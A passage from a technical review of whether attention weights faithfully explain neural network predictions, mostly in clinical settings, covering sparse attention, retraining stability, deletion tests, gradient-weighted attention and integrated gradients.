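Tutek and Šnajder count this fragility in favor of interpretability, because fewer alternative attention maps give the same prediction. The weights in the tied model clearly matter more to its output. But a model can also fail under uniform weights simply because its output layer has never received a uniform average, so the size of the loss doesn't measure faithfulness. Their preliminary results on other texts suggest that the effect may shrink in deeper networks. On movie reviews, uniform weights lowered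 the tied model's score by 56.2 points with one recurrent layer and by 7.6 points with three. They warn that their method is "by no means foolproof" and that a single bad explanation could have consequences.

### A separate score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder alone and added a second number for each word:

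c = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ hᵢ

The score sᵢ depends only on the word, so "insulin" has the same score in every summary. One version has a separate learned value for each coordinate of a word's embedding, an idea the researchers took from RETAIN.

They tested the explanations by deleting words from the anemia summaries in order of importance until the model changed its decision. When they ranked the words by attention weight alone, the added scores reduced the share of text they had to delete only slightly, from 28 to 24 percent. When they multiplied each weight by the output's gradient with respect to it, the added scores reduced the share from 10 to 2 percent, or from about 220 words to 44.

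The formula explains the difference. A map of the weights αᵢ omits sᵢ, which is half of what determines how much a hidden state counts. The gradient with respect to αᵢ includes sᵢ and also reflects how the output layer uses hᵢ. As with RETAIN, the redesign made a better explanation possible, but someone who displays only the attention weights gains little from it.

### Predictions from a snippet

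In 2020, Jain and Wallace wrote *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* with Wiegreffe and Pinter. They state that heat maps of attention over such mixed representations are misleading as explanations. Their alternative uses attention only to choose words.

A first model learns the task, and its attention weights or gradients give every word a score. A simple rule then keeps either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage, and a separate classifier learns the task from these snippets alone. For clinical trial abstracts, which average 349 words, the snippet is about a tenth of the text. The scores don't have to be faithful to the first model, because the final prediction comes from the classifier, which never receives the rest of the abstract.

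This restores the guarantee of the early glimpse networks, in which pixels outside the glimpses never reached the network. It also has the same limits. The snippet doesn't show which of its words mattered, and the rest of the text can still affect the prediction by changing which words the first model selects. In a patient's record, a diagnosis outside the snippet could influence whether the first model selects a particular blood test.

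### Sparse attention

Several researchers have tried sparse attention, which sets most weights to exactly zero so that many small weights cannot add up unnoticed. A common method, sparsemax, replaces the softmax weights with the non-negative numbers summing to one that are closest to the attention scores. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0.

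*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) tested networks on mosaics, in which the network has to find the relevant part and classify it. When a network classified a mosaic correctly but its attention missed the relevant part, the weights were usually spread out. The paper therefore tried sparsemax and a penalty on spread-out attention.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, doubted that sparse attention would help with text, because it gives zero weight to some hidden states, not to words. They measured how widely the influence on each hidden state was spread over the input words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all words equally. For recurrent models of movie reviews, the average was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In a 180-word review, that is about as spread out as equal influence from 40 words. Even if only one hidden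 state had any weight, a reader couldn't tell from the weights which words had mattered.

They then repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison between attention and gradient importance for both hidden states and words. These are the average rank correlations for the recurrent models.

| Texts | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
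| Long movie reviews | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Sparse attention identified the important hidden states almost perfectly, largely because a state with zero weight can't affect the sum. But sparse attention did little to identify the important words, except in single sentences. In transformers, the correlation for words fell on all three kinds of text, from 0.67 to 0.44 for the long reviews.

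Meister and colleagues suggest that a network under pressure to use few hidden states may encode information from more words in each one. They conclude that, without concrete evidence, nobody should assume sparse attention is easier to interpret. They used no clinical text, but a discharge summary is about ten times as long as a typical movie review, so a few hidden states would have even more words to represent.

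Recent work on language models is more encouraging. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made the self-attention inside trained transformers sparse. Transformers mix information between words through self-attention, so removing connections there limits which words can influence each other. Zeros in a recurrent model's attention layer can't undo the mixing, because the encoder has already done it before that layer.

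Their method puts a switch on every connection between two positions. Further training minimizes the expected number of open switches while keeping the model's prediction error close to a set target. If all of a position's switches are closed, it collects nothing, so the model doesn't have to put weight on a comma or a separator just to make the weights sum to one. In OLMo, a language model with seven billion parameters, 0.44 percent of the connections stayed active, and the error rose slightly, from 2.25 to about 2.29.

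Draye and colleagues checked what the remaining connections did by replacing parts of the network's computation and measuring the effect on its answers. In one test, GPT-2, a smaller language model, had to continue a repeated string of letters. Each attention head in the model computes its own set of weights. To account for 90 percent of the model's preference for the right letter, the researchers needed 61 heads in the ordinary version and 9 in the sparse one.

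This is stronger evidence than a tidy map, because it comes from changing the computation. Even so, Draye and colleagues caution that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, lists the need for further training as the main drawback. A hospital that made its model sparse this way would get explanations of the retrained model, so it would have to use that model for its predictions too. How well the method works on whole patient records is also uncertain, because Draye and colleagues trained on passages of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a quarter of an average discharge summary.

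## Whether the weights survive retraining

Retraining a network on the same records is a simple check on its attention weights. Nothing about the patients has changed, so if the weights reflected facts about the disease, they should come out roughly the same. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's eight retrained models, the weights for patients without diabetes differed from model to model. Other researchers have since repeated the exercise with up to a thousand networks.

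### Equal accuracy with different weights

A network's learned numbers start at random values, and training adjusts them a little after each random batch of examples. A number called the random seed determines the starting values and the batches. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) explain that networks with different seeds start in different places and follow different paths, so they can arrive at different solutions. If two solutions predict equally well, the training error gives no reason to prefer either one's attention weights.

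Suppose fasting glucose and HbA1c predict diabetes about equally well. During training, the attention layer multiplies the signal that updates each reading's representation by that reading's weight. If the random starting values give glucose a weight of 0.6 and HbA1c a weight of 0.2, the signal for glucose is about three times as strong. The network may then learn to use glucose sooner and give it even more weight. A different random seed could favor HbA1c instead, and the two networks would then rely on different evidence.

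Networks can also rely on the same evidence yet have different attention weights. A weight of 0.6 on a reading with an output-layer score of 1 adds 0.6 to the total, as does a weight of 0.2 on a reading with a score of 3. Recurrent networks can also get information about the same word from different hidden states.

Madhyastha and Rishabh Jain (not the Jain of Jain and Wallace) trained networks with ten seeds on several text collections, including the diabetes and anemia summaries. The recurrent networks' accuracy on the diabetes summaries averaged 87.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The attention weights changed much more. Across their experiments, 40 to 60 percent of the most important words differed from seed to seed. They usually compared the top fifth of the words. Two random selections of that size would differ in at least 80 percent of their words, so the networks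 agreed more than they would by chance. The diabetes summaries were among the least stable texts.

### The Korean diabetes study

Kim and colleagues chose diabetes because its risk factors are well known, so they could recognize a strange result. They used eight years of data from a Korean national health survey, with 33,065 people and 127 variables, to predict who had been diagnosed with diabetes or was taking medication for it. They left fasting glucose among the variables to see whether it would receive a high attention weight.

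Kim and colleagues compared four designs. The simplest had one attention layer, whose weights multiplied the variables directly. Another combined the weights from 20 attention layers into one set, in the hope that reliable layers would compensate for unreliable ones. The other two were versions of these with what the researchers call uncertainty awareness. In these versions, the network learned a mean and a variance and drew from the corresponding normal distribution instead of computing a weight directly. A penalty in training pulled the means toward zero.

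The researchers measured how concentrated the weights were with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared weights. It is 1 if a single variable has all the weight and 1/127, or about 0.008, if all 127 variables have equal weights. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally weighted variables that would be just as concentrated. To measure consistency, they trained each design ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the people each time, and correlated the average weights of every pair of networks.

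| Design | AUC | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of variables | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.948 | 0.236 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 20 layers | 0.968 | 0.048 | 21 | 0.10 |
| One layer, uncertainty | 0.965 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 20 layers, uncertainty | 0.976 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.66 |

All the designs predicted well, including a network without attention, which had an AUC of 0.977. But the attention weights of the simplest attention design were essentially unrelated from one network to the next. Its index of 0.236 implies that the largest weight in each network averaged at least 0.236. Yet no variable had an average weight above 0.062 over the ten networks, so the variable with the largest weight must have differed between networks.

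The correlation of 0.99 may not show that the problem is solved, because those weights were close to equal. Kim and colleagues attribute the consistency to the penalty, which kept all the weights small. One exception was the amount of walking, with a weight of 0.050, and a single outlier can produce a high correlation even when the other weights agree little between runs. Weights can therefore be stable because they barely distinguish one input from another.

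Each network's training data also left out different people, so the low correlations can't be attributed to the random seed alone.

### Attention and conventional statistics

Kim and colleagues then compared the weights with conventional effect sizes, which measure how strongly each variable is associated with diabetes on its own. The six variables with the largest effect sizes were age, fasting glucose, HbA1c, glucose in the urine and two survey weights, which correct for how the survey sampled households. None of these was among the six variables with the most attention in any of the four attention designs. The variables that were included walking, flu vaccination, home ownership and whether someone received a basic living allowance. A regression over all the variables showed no association between attention and effect size, with p-values from 0.48 to 0.80.

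Overlooking fasting glucose is a striking failure, but effect sizes are an imperfect standard. Two of the top six variables by effect size were survey weights, which have little to do with health. Kim and colleagues point out that conventional methods consider each variable separately, whereas a network can use combinations. A network that has HbA1c may therefore gain less from glucose.

The treatment of missing data may have distorted both lists. The researchers scaled real values to between 0 and 1 but coded missing ones as 99,999, so one unanswered question could outweigh every measurement in the networks. The effect size for HbA1c also has the opposite sign from those for age and fasting glucose, as if people with diabetes had lower HbA1c. That could happen if the calculation included the missing-value codes and people without diabetes were less likely to have had the test. The study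 is therefore better evidence that attention weights vary than that they identified the wrong variables.

### A thousand networks

In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) studied the effect of the starting values on a much larger scale. They trained 1,000 versions of an LSTM (a recurrent network) with attention, each from a different random start, on clinical time series with many variables. The tasks were predicting whether a patient would die and grouping patients by severity.

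The researchers compared the thousand networks' attention scores for the same patient. This is the right comparison for a doctor treating that patient, because averages over patients can hide disagreement about individuals. If half the networks highlighted blood pressure for one patient and oxygen for another, and the other half did the reverse, both halves could have the same average weights.

They found significant inconsistencies for individual patients. They also inspected the weight distributions by eye and found that the highest weights didn't consistently fall on the same pairs of variable and time, such as heart rate at a particular hour. They concluded that attention is unreliable for explaining clinical decisions based on such data.

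Some disagreement over the exact pairs of measurement and hour would be harmless. A heart rate at seven o'clock is usually close to the one at eight, so a doctor could learn much the same thing from two networks that highlighted different hours. It would be more serious if one network highlighted heart rate and the other highlighted kidney function.

Coarser weights can be more stable. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* compares attention over time between networks trained on different subsets of patients, including some trained without patients from one of the intensive care units. For its best design, agreement was 0.88 on a normalized scale, and the networks put weight on similar periods before the onset of sepsis. A doctor could learn from these weights roughly when the relevant changes occurred, but not which measurement changed.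 The paper argues that this agreement suggests the model's reasoning is stable, but networks can also produce similar weights that explain none of their predictions.

### Unstable and unfaithful weights

Yadav and Subbian treat inconsistent attention weights after retraining as a challenge to the faithfulness of attention as well as its reliability. The challenge to faithfulness holds only if equally good networks rely on the same evidence, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified in the earlier dispute. If one network relies on glucose and another on HbA1c, their attention maps should differ, and identical maps would be a reason to doubt that both are faithful.

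Some evidence suggests that retrained networks actually respond to different things. Madhyastha and Jain found that gradient importance changed from seed to seed in much the same way as attention. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* reports moderate variation in several gradient-based scores across ten networks. The typical standard deviation of a genetic variant's importance was 38 to 46 percent of its average.

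The choice of explanation method also affects how closely the maps from different training runs agree. For electrocardiogram classifiers trained from different initializations, *Signal or noise?* reports an average correlation between maps of 0.29 with Guided Grad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, and 0.82 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Some of the disagreement between maps therefore seems to come from the explanation method and not from the networks. The same may be true of attention.

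Attention maps that change when a model is retrained may still be faithful to the networks that produced them. The change is a much more serious problem for anyone who reads a map as a fact about the disease or the patient. If a hospital retrains its model over the weekend, a patient's map might highlight potassium on Friday and creatinine on Monday, even though the blood tests and predicted risk are the same. Both maps could be right about their networks, but neither shows that potassium or creatinine is endangering the patient.

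Researchers who use attention to generate hypotheses face the same problem. *Interpretable high-order knowledge graph neural network for predicting synthetic lethality* studies pairs of genes whose joint loss kills a cell, which makes them possible targets for cancer drugs. It retrained an older attention model with three random seeds and found that the distribution of weights for one gene pair changed each time. One pair is a small sample, but a laboratory that followed up the highest weights could have chosen its experiments partly by chance. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating the internal circuits of language models trained on data about a disease as a definitive account of that disease unless the circuits recur across several random starts.

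### Telling the two apart

A crossed experiment could distinguish weights that differ between networks but are faithful from weights that are unfaithful. Researchers would start with two equally accurate networks, A and B, whose maps highlight different entries in one patient's record. They would remove the entries that A's map highlights and run both networks, then restore those entries, remove the same number of entries that B's map highlights, and run both again.

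Suppose network A's predicted risk falls by 0.30 when its own highlighted entries are deleted and by 0.05 when B's are, while network B's falls by 0.30 without B's entries and by 0.05 without A's. The networks would then seem to rely on different evidence, and each map would describe its own network reasonably well. If A's predicted risk instead fell by 0.05 without its own entries and by 0.30 without B's, A's map would have missed what A relied on. The entries must be deleted from the record itself, because removing a hidden state could also remove information from other entries. Even then, a network that loses glucose may use HbA1c instead, so a small fall for one patient wouldn't settle whether the network had relied on glucose.

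Another approach is to generate data for which the relevant evidence is known. In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) gave networks sets of 250 items. The items were handwritten digits, cells from breast tumors or points described by four numbers. In the simplest task, a set was positive if it contained an item of one particular type. In the AND task, it had to contain two particular types, and in the XOR task, exactly one of the two. The networks learned only from the labels of whole sets. The encoder processed each item separately, so mixing between items could not make the weights harder to interpret.

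For each task, the researchers took the five most accurate configurations (choices of settings such as layer size) and trained each one 100 times. They calculated the probability that a relevant item in a positive set got a higher weight than an irrelevant one. The averages for the nine tasks ranged from 0.59 to 0.84, so attention usually contained useful information.

Some accurate networks had very poor attention maps. In the AND task with tumor cells, the researchers looked at the most accurate tenth of the networks from each configuration. In one configuration, the best and worst attention map scores in this group differed by 0.81. Since no score can exceed 1, the worst network ranked a relevant cell above an irrelevant one at most 19 percent of the time. The label depended on the relevant cells, so it's hard to see how this network could have predicted well by relying mainly on the cells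 it weighted most.

This is much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than a difference between two maps. Accuracy was also a poor indicator of the quality of the weights, with an average correlation of 0.12 or less in seven of the nine tasks.

*CAR-MIL* (2026) checks attention against known evidence and then removes the most heavily weighted items. When attention was trained using counterfactuals, the model's confidence fell steadily as more of these items were removed, which did not happen with standard attention. The counterfactually trained weights also matched the known evidence better.

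### Averaging over many networks

Haab and colleagues averaged the attention weights of 20 networks to reduce the risk of a bad map, which they defined as one scoring 0.65 or below. The table shows how often the averaged map was bad.

| Task | One network | 20 from one configuration | 20 from several configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, one type | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Points, AND | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
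| Digits, AND | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Tumor cells, one type | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tumor cells, AND | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tumor cells, XOR | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging helped in most cases, especially with the tumor cells. It works best when most networks have good maps and the bad ones make different mistakes. When the networks of one configuration often fail, averaging more of them may not help, which is probably why mixing configurations was usually safer.

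A doctor wants to know why a particular network raised an alarm, but an averaged map shows what many networks attend to on average. If ten networks rely on glucose and ten on HbA1c, the average highlights both. This helps a researcher who wants to know where information about diabetes can be found, but it misdescribes each of the 20 networks. A hospital that displayed the averaged map would at least have to use the networks' combined prediction also.

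Madhyastha and Jain instead averaged a single network's learned parameters over the course of its training, so the hospital would still have one network with its own attention map. In one comparison, this reduced the disagreement between seeds by about 60 percent. For diabetes, the standard deviation of the convolutional networks' accuracy fell from 2.26 to 0.25 points, but their average accuracy also fell, from 87.4 to 85.9 percent. The recurrent networks lost no accuracy.

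Neither kind of averaging can correct a mistake that all the networks share. Kim and colleagues averaged over ten networks to produce their lists of the most important variables, and none of the lists included fasting glucose.

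## Removing what attention points to: deletion tests and gradient-weighted attention

To test directly whether an attention map shows which inputs a network relies on, researchers remove the highlighted inputs and see whether the network's prediction changes. They have run these deletion tests on attention weights since 2019, first on text and more recently on intensive-care records.

### Deleting states until the decision changes

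Serrano and Smith tested networks that sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, choosing among five or ten classes. They set some of the weights in a trained network's last attention layer to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. Without the rescaling, the summary vector would have shrunk toward zero in a way that never occurred in training. They then reran the output layer and checked whether the predicted class changed.

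The test is deliberately easy for attention to pass. It removes hidden states rather than words, so it doesn't penalize the weights when the encoder mixes information between words.

Serrano and Smith first removed only the state with the largest weight and compared this with removing a randomly chosen state. The top state usually had the larger effect, as it should if the weights are faithful. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the top state's weight was larger by 0.4. In recurrent networks that weighted whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90 percent of documents, even though the documents averaged only 4 to 16 sentences, depending on the collection. They suggest that several sentences may each be enough to identify a topic.

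They therefore kept removing states, in order of importance, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared four rankings: by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of that gradient and the weight.

The patient with visits in January, April and September shows how these rankings can differ. The visits had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the output layer gave their hidden states the values 0, 2 and −1, and the predicted probability was 0.60. Suppose the model raises an alarm above 0.50. January is first in the attention ranking, but removing it raises the probability to 0.77, and the alarm stops only when April is removed too. With a linear output layer, the gradient of the total with respect to a visit's weight is the value of its hidden state, so April is first in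 the gradient ranking. Removing April alone changes the weights of January and September to 0.88 and 0.12 and lowers the probability to 0.47, which stops the alarm after one removal instead of two.

Serrano and Smith found the same pattern in trained networks. Removing items in order of attention often changed the decision after fewer removals than a random order did, but ranking by gradient was clearly better. In 10 of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention often did slightly better than gradient alone, so the attention weights added some information.

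In many networks, the decision changed only after a large share of the states was removed, even with the best ranking. This was most striking in recurrent networks that weighted every word, where a decision could depend on hundreds of small weights. The decision changed much sooner when the encoder mixed each word only with its close neighbors, and sooner still without an encoder. In networks without an encoder, attention ranked the states about as well as gradients did, or better. This is another reason to expect attention to explain decisions better in models such as RETAIN.

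### A test on intensive-care forecasts

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, applied this method to a network that forecasts the next values of a patient's irregularly timed hospital measurements. For each variable, the network keeps the latest value, the time since that reading and the recent rate of change. To forecast one variable, it uses one attention layer over the latest values of all the variables and another over their rates of change. Each vector these layers weigh comes from a single variable, so no encoder has mixed evidence from different variables before attention is applied.

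Joshi and Hauskrecht used a public collection of intensive-care records with 37 variables. For every forecast, they set the three largest weights in each layer to zero, rescaled the others and measured the squared error. The error rose by an average of 0.0417, from about 0.002. Removing the three smallest weights instead lowered it by about 0.00001. The effect of removing the largest weights varied widely between variables. The error for oxygen saturation rose more than a hundredfold, while the error for troponin I, a marker of heart damage, rose by about a fifth. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

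The result does show that the forecasts depend on the heavily weighted variables, which a list of medically sensible variables could not show. But removing the three smallest weights was almost certain to have little effect, because it can hardly change a weighted sum if they are close to zero. Removing the three largest also enlarges all the other weights, many times over if those three made up most of the total, and this may cause some of the added error.

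The study also did not compare its ranking with a gradient ranking or a random one, which had been the most informative comparison in 2019, so readers cannot tell whether three other variables would have mattered more. Squared error measures how far a forecast is from the truth, whereas faithfulness concerns what produced the forecast. Removing a variable that influenced the forecast would lower the error if the forecast moved closer to the truth.

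One of the researchers' own examples shows what the weights leave out. A critically ill patient's last lactate reading was 16.96 mmol/L, and the network forecast 21.33. Bicarbonate had the largest attention weight, at 0.22, ahead of lactate itself at 0.17. But the network calculates its forecast by adding adjustments to the last reading:

16.96 + 4.13 + 0.24 = 21.33

The attention layers produced only the 4.13 and the 0.24. Four fifths of the forecast came from the last lactate reading, which bypassed the attention layers. A doctor who saw only the attention weights would think bicarbonate was the main influence.

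### Self-attention

These tests are fairly easy to run because each network's last attention layer has one set of weights for each prediction. In a transformer, self-attention gives every position in the record its own weights over all the positions, so there is no single set.

Each position i computes three vectors from its current representation: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The query of one position and the key of another determine a score:

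sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in each query. A softmax over all positions j turns the scores into attention weights αᵢⱼ, and position i receives the weighted sum of the values vⱼ. Each such calculation, with its own learned matrices, is called a head. A layer runs several heads in parallel and combines their results, and the next layer does the same with the new representations.

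The number of attention weights grows with the square of the record's length. For a record with 200 entries, each head computes 200 × 200 = 40,000 weights. A modest transformer with four layers of eight heads computes 1.28 million, of which 6,400 fall on any one entry, so no single number is that entry's weight.

Averaging attention weights across heads can be misleading because heads can do different jobs, and one that puts most of its weight on near-empty positions counts as much as one that focuses on the decisive blood test. In later layers, the weights apply to representations that already contain information from other entries. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) also notes that attention patterns are harder to interpret in deeper layers because the representations are more abstract. Each layer also adds its result to what the position already contained, so an entry's information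 can reach the next layer without any attention weight.

Attention rollout, which some of the electrocardiogram studies used, combines the attention weights from all layers and uses no other information. It therefore produces the same map for every possible diagnosis of a given recording and can't show whether the output layer used the information that reached it.

### Gradient-weighted attention

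*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) introduced a score that depends on the output being explained. The calculation starts from one output y, such as the model's score for in-hospital death, and the gradient of y with respect to every attention weight in the network.

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods, describes the main steps. Within each layer, the method multiplies every attention weight by its gradient, replaces negative products with zero and averages over the heads:

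Ā = average over heads of max(0, A × ∂y/∂A)

A is the table of attention weights for one head. In the example with three visits, treated as a single head, January has a weight of 0.67 and a gradient of 0, so its score is

0.67 × 0 = 0

although it received two thirds of the attention. April scores about 0.24 × 2, or roughly 0.5. September's product is 0.09 × (−1), which is negative, so it also becomes zero.

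The method then combines the layers in a table R, which records how relevant each position's original content is to each position's current representation. At the start, every position is relevant only to itself, so R is an identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. From the first layer to the last, the method updates the table:

R ← R + ĀR

Suppose that in an earlier layer the April position drew on the January visit with an adjusted weight of 0.4. If the last layer gives April a score of 0.5, January receives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for the information that reached the output through April. Plain attention weights don't show this kind of mixing. The final scores are the row of R for the position from which the network makes its prediction.

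For a network with one attention layer, this is close to the product ranking that Serrano and Smith tried. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) reports that the full method explained self-attention better than several earlier ones.

The method still misses some effects. September lowered the predicted risk, but its score is zero. January's direct score is also zero, although removing that visit changed the prediction. The gradient treats each weight as if it could change alone, so it leaves out the effect of January's weight moving to the other two visits. The method also follows information only through the attention layers, although the layers between them in a transformer can change what a representation contains.

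### Integrated gradients

The main competitor in clinical tests has been integrated gradients, which doesn't need an attention layer. It compares the patient's record x with a reference record x⁰, such as one filled with zeros or typical values. It moves from the reference to the real record in small steps, computes the gradient at each step and multiplies the average gradient for each input by the total change in that input:

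IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path)

The results for all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x⁰), where F is the model's output. This is the whole difference between the two predictions.

Averaging the gradient along a path matters when a model's response levels off. Suppose a risk score rises by 1 for each unit of lactate up to 4 and then stays flat. For a patient with a lactate of 10, the ordinary gradient is zero because a slightly higher or lower reading would not change the score. The average gradient along the path from a reference of 0 is 0.4, and 10 × 0.4 = 4, the full amount that lactate added to the score. This method requires many runs of the model instead of one.

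### Six methods on MIMIC-IV

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods and four others on hospital records from MIMIC-IV. The models predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The datasets had between 137,778 and 220,853 samples, with diagnosis codes, laboratory results and the time between them. The researchers explained only about 1,000 randomly chosen samples because some of the methods are slow.

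They trained three models for each task. StageNet is a recurrent network, StageAttn is the same network with an added self-attention layer, and the third model is a transformer. Six of the nine model-task pairs have the attention weights that gradient-weighted attention requires.

Of the other four methods, DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference record back through the network in one step. GIM adjusts the gradients to account for how a softmax redistributes weight. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered versions of the record. SHAP estimates each input's average effect when added to different combinations of the other inputs. A random ranking served as the baseline.

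Fan and colleagues scored each method by

comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

so a method with a comprehensiveness of 0.50 and a sufficiency of 0.05 would score 0.475. The table shows how many pairs each method won against integrated gradients and against the random ranking.

| Method | Wins against integrated gradients | Wins against random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
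| Integrated gradients | – | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 1 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention also beat GIM in all six pairs, and DeepLIFT, LIME and SHAP in five each. It was weakest on the transformer that predicted length of stay, which was only 24 percent accurate, compared with 59 percent for StageNet. Fan and colleagues think the transformer's poor training explains the result.

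The clearest advantage of gradient-weighted attention was its speed, about 15 times that of integrated gradients. Explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. The researchers' other figures imply 40 to 50 hours for integrated gradients and about three for gradient-weighted attention.

The advantage in faithfulness is much less certain. If the two leading methods were equally good, gradient-weighted attention would still win at least four of six independent comparisons about a third of the time. These six comparisons aren't independent, since they share patients and model designs. The win counts also don't show the size of each win. The evidence better supports calling the two methods comparable, as the researchers do in one passage, than calling either one the most faithful.

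The ketoacidosis results also provide little evidence about explanations for alarms. The transformer was 99.7 percent accurate on this task but had an F1 score of 0.09, which implies that no more than about 3 or 4 patients in 1,000 had the condition. In a random sample of 1,000, nearly all the explanations would therefore have been for patients the model correctly classified as negative, although a doctor would mostly want explanations for the others.

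Fan and colleagues conclude that attention can explain predictions faithfully and efficiently "when leveraged properly". But the six methods they tested didn't include plain attention weights, so a hospital whose software displays those weights can't cite the study in their favor. The benchmark also doesn't show how much the weights contributed to the winning score, because it didn't include a ranking by the weights' gradients alone. In the 2019 tests, that ranking did almost as well as ranking by the product of the weights and their gradients.

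The exact formula is also in some doubt. The researchers describe weighting attention maps by gradients, but they cite Chefer and colleagues' earlier method from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which multiplies the gradients by relevance scores traced back through the network rather than by the attention weights.

They suggest adding attention layers to recurrent models to make them easier to explain. StageAttn was nearly as good as StageNet at predicting death (AUC 0.944 versus 0.958) and length of stay. For ketoacidosis, its AUC was also close (0.845 versus 0.860), but its F1 score was much lower (0.06 versus 0.17). A hospital could instead keep its recurrent model and use integrated gradients, if it can accept the longer running time.

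### Plain attention weights in the comparison

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) did include plain attention weights in their deletion tests in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. Their main subject is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal representations into recurring patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. To evaluate it, they ran the tests on it and many other methods.

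They used the first 48 hours of 28,626 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV to predict death in the hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays of more than seven days. They report attention results for four models. Two are the same transformer with and without pretraining to forecast measurements. The other two are HyMaTE, which combines a transformer with another type of sequence model, and STraTS, a transformer that takes in exact values and times.

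For each ranking, Yeo and colleagues removed a growing share of the top-ranked events, up to half of the record, and averaged the change in the predicted probability. They tested three kinds of removal: deleting the events, replacing each value with the median for that variable, and replacing it with the same patient's nearest reading of that variable in time. A higher average indicates a better ranking.

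| Model | Ranking | Deleted | Replaced with median | Replaced with nearby reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| | Random | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Pretrained transformer | Attention | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.061 | 0.086 | 0.051 |
| | Random | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | Attention | 0.143 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
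| | Integrated gradients | 0.066 | 0.098 | 0.049 |
| | Random | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| STraTS | Attention | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.067 |
| | Random | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.007 |

Attention was better than the random ranking in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often by a wide margin. Whether it was better than integrated gradients depended on how the removed events were handled. When they were deleted, attention did better in three of the four models, though only barely in the pretrained transformer. When they were replaced with medians, integrated gradients did better in all four, and attention did worse than random in STraTS. When they were replaced with nearby readings, integrated gradients did clearly better in two models and slightly better in the plain transformer, and the two methods were practically tied in HyMaTE.

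The reversal may be partly due to what each method measures. Yeo and colleagues used each variable's median as the reference for integrated gradients, because it scored better than another reference they tried. A reading near the median therefore gets almost no credit, however much the model learned from the fact that someone took it. An attention weight applies to the whole event, including its presence in the record. In intensive care, the presence of a test can be informative because doctors order some tests only when they are worried. Deleting the event removes that information, but replacing its value does not.

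Attention's score also changed less than that of integrated gradients in one test on new patients. The researchers applied the plain transformer they had trained on MIMIC-III to predict death to later patients from MIMIC-IV. When they replaced the removed readings with nearby ones, attention's score barely changed, from 0.100 to 0.097, while that of integrated gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045.

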